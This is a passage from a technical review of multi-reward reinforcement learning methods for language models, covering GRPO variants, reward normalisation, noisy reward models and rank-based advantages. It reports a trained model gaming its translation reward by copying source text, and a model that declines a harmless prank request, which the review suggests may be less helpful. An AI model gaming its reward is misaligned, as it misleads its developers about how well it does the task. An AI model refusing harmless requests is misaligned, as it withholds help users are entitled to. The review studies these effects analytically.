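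On helpfulness and harmlessness, the hard rule raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 5.60 to 5.70. GDPO also reached 5.70 with eight answers per prompt instead of four. With eight answers, GD²PO's lead shrank to 0.02, even though conflicts were more common. The same reward models supplied the training rewards and the test scores, so these results don't show whether the answers were better. In one example, a user asks for pranks to play on a neighbour. The GD²PO model advises against pranks altogether, which the paper presents as an improvement, although many users would find that answer less helpful.

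### A separate policy for each reward

Instead of combining rewards during training, a developer can combine models afterwards. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, propose a method called PRISM that trains one "positive" policy for each reward and one "negative" policy for answers that do badly on any of them. All the policies share one language model and differ only in a short learned prefix. For each token, PRISM combines their logits, the scores that determine the probability of each possible next token:

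$$z = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k z_k^{+} - \gamma z^{-}$$

The weights satisfy $\sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1$. A user can change them after training, whereas changing a reward weight in GDPO requires a new training run. On one set of tool-calling tasks, giving more weight to correctness, format or length gave the best result on that measure. In one example, the user wanted to buy cinema tickets. The model called the purchase tool when most of the weight was on correctness, but wrote a well-formed call to look up showtimes when most of it was on format.

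Every positive policy updates the shared model during training, so conflicting rewards can still pull its parameters in different directions. Only the prefixes are unaffected by this conflict.

PRISM's largest gain was on science questions, where DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 62.7 overall, against 45.0 with GDPO. Much of this gain came from format. On GPQA, the harder of the two tests, 81% of answers had the right format after PRISM and 26% after GDPO, while accuracy was 33% and 28%. A reported gain of 8.0 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B appears to rest on an arithmetic error. Each of the other test scores is the average of three percentages, but PRISM's three percentages on GPQA (88.0, 29.2 and 25.7) average 47.6, not the printed 58.5. Correcting this reduces the gain to 2.6 points. On tool calling, PRISM and GDPO were about equal on the strict measure of accuracy, at 36.2% and 36.4%.

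With three rewards, PRISM runs four versions of the model for every token. Liang and colleagues found that response time rose only from 2.01 to 2.12 seconds, because the hardware can process the four versions in parallel. The total computation still grows with the number of rewards, so a busy server could handle fewer users.

### A separate reward for each part of the answer

Some conflicts arise only because training applies every reward to the whole answer. *TAPO* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) trains models to translate a mathematics problem into English and then solve it. If all the answers in a group are correct, only the translation score varies, so GRPO with summed rewards discourages correct reasoning that follows a below-average translation. Normalising each reward separately would have the same problem in such a group. *TAPO* reports that, with summed rewards, about 30% of answers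 had an advantage with the wrong sign, either negative for a correct answer or positive for an incorrect one.

Translation Augmented Policy Optimization (TAPO) normalises the two rewards separately and gives the reasoning tokens only the reasoning advantage. The translation tokens receive a mixture:

$$A^{\text{translation}} = 0.25\,\hat{A}^{\text{translation}} + 0.75\,\hat{A}^{\text{reasoning}}$$

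TAPO includes the reasoning advantage because a good translation should help the model solve the problem. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in eleven languages, TAPO raised accuracy from 75.5% with summed rewards to 77.1% for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 74.1% to 76.4% for Llama 3.2 3B. It also did better than summed rewards on two other test sets. Huang and colleagues didn't compare it with GDPO, so part of the gain may come from normalising the rewards separately.

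Separating the rewards did not prevent over-optimisation. With xCOMET as the translation reward, Qwen learned to copy the source text for some languages. The average rating from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the held-out judge, fell from 84 to 51 out of 100 for German translations and from 8 to 0 for Swahili. Average accuracy in mathematics was still 76.2%, so the problem was hard to detect from the reasoning reward. Replacing xCOMET with the string-based metric chrF++ avoided the problem and raised the German rating to 87.

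TAPO needs rewards that belong to different parts of the output. It can't separate adequacy from fluency, since both depend on the same words.

### The case for a weighted sum

Weighted sums specify how a gain on one requirement makes up for a loss on another, which Yamashita and colleagues consider a drawback. But a translation model has to strike some balance between adequacy and fluency, even if nobody has stated one. If training ignores conflicting answers, the balance depends on the starting model and on which comparisons happen to occur. Weights at least let a developer state the trade-off and revise it. This argument for weights applies to sums of rewards on a meaningful common scale, but not to normalising each reward separately within each group.

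A weighted sum is also compatible with Pareto dominance, because no policy can dominate one that has the highest possible weighted sum for some positive weights. Rownak and colleagues also cite a result that weighted sums can find every good compromise if policies can act at random. This weakens the earlier objection based on models scoring (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). A policy that behaves like each of the first two half the time averages (0.5, 0.5), which dominates the third. This isn't very satisfying for translation, because each reader would get either an adequate text or a fluent one.

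Their own method, for controlling a hybrid vehicle, gives the policy the weights as an input and trains it on many random sets of weights. An operator can then choose the trade-off after training, as with PRISM, but without running several policies at once.

Dominance ranks fewer pairs of answers as the number of rewards grows. If the rewards are graded and unrelated, one answer dominates the other in half of pairs with two rewards, one in eight with four, and about one in 500 with ten. Adequacy and fluency tend to conflict among good translations of the same sentence, so dominance would be rare even with just those two rewards. As a compromise, *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) sets each answer's basic advantage by its Pareto rank in the group and uses the developer's weights to adjust the advantages of answers with the same rank.

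## Chat and medical answers scored by noisy reward models

Comparing answers on several rewards only helps if the scores are accurate. Scores for chat replies and medical advice usually come from learned reward models, whose errors can be larger than the real difference between two answers of similar quality.

### How dividing by the standard deviation amplifies noise

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes an answer's score as $r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $f_i$ is its true quality and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with variance $\tau^2$. The variance of the scores in a group is then about $\text{Var}(f) + \tau^2$, and GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the square root of this variance. Every group with varying scores therefore produces advantages of the same overall size, even if the variation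 is mostly noise.

Suppose the noise in a reward model's scores has a standard deviation of 0.1. For one prompt, the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 0.3, so noise makes up 10% of the variance in the scores. For another prompt, true quality has a standard deviation of 0.03, and noise makes up 92%. If GRPO only subtracts the mean, the total squared advantage of the first group is about nine times that of the second, and noise makes up 18% of the total across both groups. Also dividing by each group's standard deviation gives the two groups equal weight and raises the share of noise to 51%.

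The division enlarges real differences and errors by the same factor, so it doesn't make either group noisier. It does harm by giving more weight to groups that contain little information.

Li and colleagues tested this with Darling, a method that rewards both quality and variety. A classifier finds which of the eight answers to a prompt have the same meaning. An answer's diversity is the share of the other seven that differ from it in meaning. Darling multiplies this share by the reward model's quality score and leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

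They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 chat prompts, with and without the division. They also tried rewarding quality alone, and a simpler diversity measure based on four-word sequences that appear in no other answer. Each cell below gives the result with the division, then the result without it. The first two columns are win rates judged by GPT-4o, and the AlpacaEval figure adjusts for answer length.

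| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Distinct answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7% / 52.6% | 61.1% / 68.1% | 2.08 / 2.28 |
| Quality × new word sequences | 48.5% / 53.8% | 65.3% / 71.9% | 2.79 / 3.59 |
| Quality × different meanings | 51.6% / 55.2% | 69.7% / 68.8% | 3.35 / 5.49 |

Removing the division improved eight of the nine results, and the one decline, of 0.9 points, is well within the margin of error. The ablation also suggests that much of Darling's main result comes from removing the division, which its GRPO baseline keeps. Darling beats that baseline by 6.4 points on AlpacaEval and 7.7 points in creative writing. Removing the division from the baseline, without adding a diversity reward, gains 3.8 and 7.0 points respectively. Of Darling's improvements, only the increase in variety comes mainly from the diversity reward.

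The division made little difference in mathematics, where the reward was exact, which fits the noise explanation. But removing the division also changes the size of the updates, and the ablation doesn't control for this. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) has a similar problem. It reports faster improvement and a higher peak reward after replacing the division with a fixed multiplier of 6, which makes updates larger for any group whose standard deviation is above one-sixth. The peak reward also isn't a held-out measure.

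Dividing by the group's standard deviation isn't always harmful, either. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trains models to recommend items, with a reward based on the share of people who named each item. If 40 people responded, the division can amplify one person's vote up to 40 times. One run without length control diverged, but a different model, with 2 billion parameters, trained normally with length control, and the division helped it.

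### A bound on the signal from one prompt

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, derive a limit on how clear the training signal from a single prompt can be. They define the signal-to-noise ratio as the length of the expected gradient divided by the typical error when $G$ answers are used to estimate it. If the scores have variance $\text{RV}$ and their noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then

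$$\text{SNR} \le \sqrt{G}\,\frac{\sqrt{\text{RV}}}{\sigma}$$

They conclude that noise dominates when the variance of the scores is low relative to the noise, but the bound is too loose to show this. $\text{RV}$ includes the noise, so it can't be smaller than $\sigma^2$, and the bound never falls below $\sqrt{G}$, or 2.8 for eight answers.

Their proof needs only a small change to give a more useful result. The noise averages to zero in the expected gradient, so only the variance of true quality contributes to the signal:

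$$\text{SNR} \le \sqrt{G}\,\frac{\sqrt{\text{Var}(f)}}{\sigma}$$

For the two prompts above, with eight answers each, this gives limits of 8.5 and 0.85. The published bound gives 8.9 and 3.0.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to rank prompts by the variance of their scores and train only on the highest-ranked ones, which together supply a chosen share of the total variance. This filter improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and code. However, they acknowledge that high variance can be noise when the reward model is learned. The filter could then favour the prompts on which the reward model is most erratic.

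*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) tries to separate signal from noise. Its reward model gives a range for each score, and the method treats the width of that range as noise. It then multiplies each advantage by

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{signal}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{signal}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise},i}^2}$$

If the ranges were accurate, this factor would be 0.90 for the first prompt and 0.08 for the second. The factor doesn't help when the reward model gives a narrow range around a wrong score.

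### Rewards of unequal reliability

The same arithmetic applies to two rewards for one group of answers. Suppose one reward has a true standard deviation of 0.3 and the other 0.03, and both have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the rewards are uncorrelated, noise makes up 18% of the variance in the advantage under summed GRPO and 51% under per-reward normalisation.

More generally, let $q_k$ be the share of reward $k$'s variance that is noise. For uncorrelated rewards with equal weights, the share of noise in the advantage is

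$$\frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2\,q_k}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2} \quad \text{(summed)}, \qquad \frac{1}{K}\sum_k q_k \quad \text{(normalised separately)}$$

The per-reward normalisation that *MO-GRPO* and Liu, Dong and colleagues propose therefore increases the share of noise when the rewards with the least variance are also the noisiest. It reduces that share when the noisiest rewards vary most, as in the 50-armed bandit problem.

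This conclusion is an inference from the algebra. None of these studies tests it directly by adding a known amount of noise to one of two rewards and comparing the methods. The closest is *Two is better than one* (2026), where one reward was the model's certainty about its own answers, which can be high even when they are wrong. When the researchers normalised the rewards separately, accuracy stayed at its peak. With a plain sum, it peaked early and then gradually fell. They attribute the decline to the reward with more variance dominating the sum. If that was the certainty reward, normalisation helped by reducing the influence of the less reliable reward, as the formula predicts.

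Li and colleagues also tried normalising quality and diversity separately before adding them. This gave 53.2% on AlpacaEval and 5.23 distinct answers per prompt, close to Darling's results. Separate normalisation can therefore work with learned scorers, although they did not compare it with a plain sum in this experiment.

Adding the rewards first doesn't reliably prevent noise amplification. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), agents receive an extra reward on top of the one for completing the task. When every attempt at a task fails, only the extra reward varies, and GRPO enlarges even tiny differences in it to full size. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that opposing rewards can have the same effect, because they cancel out in the total and leave a small standard deviation.

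The second paper uses GDPO instead and relies on the small constant $\epsilon$ in the denominator to stabilise a reward that barely varies. This works only if the reward's standard deviation is not much larger than $\epsilon$. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.0001 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the constant reduces the advantages by only 1%.

Wang and colleagues show that purely random updates move a model's parameters a distance that grows with the square root of the number of steps. A systematic error, which always pushes in the same direction, can move them in proportion to the number of steps. If a reward model slightly prefers longer answers, for example, amplifying that preference can lead to over-optimisation.

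### A reward model that prefers long answers

*MO-GRPO* tests such a case. The researchers trained Qwen and Llama models to follow general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. The first reward came from RM-Mistral-7B, a reward model that tends to prefer long answers. The second compared an answer's length $L$ with the length of a reference answer:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} L/(0.9\,L_{\text{ref}}) & \text{if } L < 0.9\,L_{\text{ref}} \\ 1 & \text{if } 0.9\,L_{\text{ref}} \le L \le 1.1\,L_{\text{ref}} \\ 1.1\,L_{\text{ref}}/L & \text{if } L > 1.1\,L_{\text{ref}} \end{cases}$$

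| Training | Qwen: reward model | Qwen: length | Llama: reward model | Llama: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.55 | 0.42 | 5.26 | 0.42 |
| Summed GRPO | 5.81 | 0.36 | 5.56 | 0.37 |
| Dr. GRPO | 6.24 | 0.34 | 5.90 | 0.34 |
| MO-GRPO | 5.51 | 0.44 | 5.28 | 0.42 |

Summed GRPO raised the reward model's score but lowered the length reward, and Dr. GRPO moved both further in the same directions. MO-GRPO left both rewards close to their starting values.

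*MO-GRPO* argues that staying close to the base model is the best outcome when two important rewards conflict like this. That would be true only if no model could improve on one reward without losing on the other, which the experiment doesn't show. The length reward had a lot of room for improvement, since an answer 2.6 times as long as the reference scores 0.42. If staying close to the base model were best, there would also be no reason to train it.

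Other experiments suggest that answers can improve without getting longer. In Li and colleagues' experiments, ordinary GRPO with only a quality reward raised the length-adjusted win rate from 31.9% to 48.7%. *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical question-answering system from Alibaba whose comprehensiveness score rose from 0.165 to 0.206 after training with several normalised rewards, including one based on user feedback. Its answers also became 3% shorter. The models and tests differ from MO-GRPO's, but in both cases training achieved a better result than staying near the starting model would have.

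The rewards may have hardly moved under MO-GRPO because they largely cancelled each other out in the advantages. If the two rewards had a correlation of −0.9 within a group, the MO-GRPO advantages would have a standard deviation of 0.45, compared with 1 under summed GRPO, so the KL penalty would have relatively more influence. After the opposite effects of length cancel, the remaining signal includes both useful differences in quality between answers of similar length and the reward model's noise.

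It is also unclear which model gave the best answers, because both measures in the table were training rewards. The higher reward-model scores under summed GRPO could reflect better content or just longer text. MO-GRPO probably prevented some over-optimisation, but it may also have prevented real improvement. A separate judge that adjusts for length could help settle this.

### Fixing the scale before training

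Xu, Liu and colleagues put the rewards on a common scale without using each group's own standard deviation. Before reinforcement learning, the model answers a large set of validation questions. The scores of these answers give a mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ for each reward, which stay fixed for the rest of training:

$$\tilde{r}_k = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k},\,-5,\,5\right)$$

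Clipping raises any value below −5 to −5 and lowers any value above 5 to 5. The system then combines the rewards and passes the total to GRPO.

The table shows the value that different methods give the best of three answers in a near-tie, measured from the group's average. The frozen standard deviation is assumed to be 0.4, and its row shows the value before GRPO's own normalisation.

| Method | Scores 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 | Scores 0, 0.50, 1 |
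|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Subtract the mean only | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Frozen standard deviation | 0.13 | 1.25 |
| Ranks | 2 | 2 |

With a frozen scale, a reward that barely varies within a group has little influence if another reward varies normally. A nearly satisfied reward also loses influence as its scores move closer together. But GRPO still normalises the total, which amplifies noise to full size when every reward's scores are nearly tied within the group.

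The frozen standard deviation also combines variation between questions with variation among answers to the same question. If a reward model's average score per question has a standard deviation of 0.9, but its scores for answers to the same question have a standard deviation of only 0.1, the pooled standard deviation is about 0.91. The normalised reward then has a standard deviation of only about 0.11 within a group, so another reward could easily dominate it. The scale can also become outdated. If the model improves so much that most scores are more than five standard deviations above the old mean, clipping makes those scores equal. In the Japanese translation test, precomputed statistics did slightly worse than normalisation within each group.

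Xu, Liu and colleagues also tried to make every reward contribute equally by adjusting its weight during training. They calculated each reward's contribution from its weighted average in the batch, then lowered the weights of rewards that contributed too much and raised the weights of those that contributed too little. The weights and rewards oscillated, and the reward for calling an image-search tool collapsed late in training. The researchers explain that the model learned easy goals such as format first, so the method shifted weight to goals the model couldn't yet learn and amplified their noise. The model then forgot the format, and the cycle repeated.

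This failure is weak evidence about per-reward normalisation, which equalises how much the rewards vary rather than their averages. Adding a constant to a reward changes its average but doesn't affect GRPO's advantages. The frozen normalisation also sets each average to about zero at the start of training. If the method used these normalised averages, as the description implies, the shares were ratios of numbers close to zero, so small changes in the averages could change the shares a lot.

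Their preferred method multiplies each reward's base weight by three factors. The first rises when the reward is below its target, the second rises when average confidence in the answers is low, and the third falls when the reward correlates with others:

$$W_k^{\text{redundancy}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \ne k} |\rho_{kl}|}$$

Two scorers that agree perfectly each lose half their weight, which removes the double counting that per-reward normalisation leaves in place. But because of the absolute value, two directly opposed rewards also lose half their weight, even though neither is redundant.

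None of the three factors directly measures how reliable a scorer is. In the same project, a model trained to predict whether users liked or disliked an answer was right only 61% of the time. If a reward is that unreliable and stays below its target, the first factor still increases the reward's weight.

### Ranks instead of scores

Developers usually train reward models on pairs of answers, with labels for which one people preferred. The models may therefore be better at ordering answers than at measuring how much better one is. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, use only the order. Their method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization, gives the answer with rank $\rho_i$ in its group the advantage

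$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4(\rho_i - 1)}{G-1}$$

The best answer gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. As in the dementia-care experiment, ranking limits the effect of a single extreme score. Any change to the reward's scale that preserves the order also leaves the advantages unchanged.

Ranking can exaggerate small differences even more than standardising does. For scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.90, GRPO gives advantages of −0.73, −0.68 and 1.41. Ranking gives −2, 0 and 2, so the two nearly equal answers end up far apart. Choi and colleagues intend this because they assume that small differences in order are reliable. That assumption is doubtful for medical answers, since experts judged up to half of the pairs in Xu, Liu and colleagues' data to be about equally correct.

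Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarisation and chat, and used GPT-5 to compare GOPO's results with GRPO's. At the end of training, GOPO's win rate ranged from 49% to 59% across models, tasks and sampling temperatures, and averaged about 54%. With the largest model, its win rate on chat was below 50% in five of the 24 comparisons in their tables, which contradicts their claim that GOPO is guaranteed to tie or win whenever training stops. GOPO reached a higher score earlier in training on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model follows instructions.

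In the reported experiments, GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. Part of that speed may come from larger updates. With eight answers, GOPO's advantages have a standard deviation of 1.31, compared with 1 for GRPO, and its model moves away from the reference model faster. Rescaling the ranks to a standard deviation of 1 would make the comparison fairer.

GOPO's experiments used only one reward at a time. If a developer ranked responses separately by each of several rewards and added the results, each reward's contribution would have the same variance in every group without ties, however unreliable its scorer. In the group of four translations used earlier, the advantages would be 0, 1.33, −1.33 and 0. The second translation would have the highest advantage, as with per-reward normalisation, but the size of the differences in adequacy and fluency would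 no longer affect the advantages.
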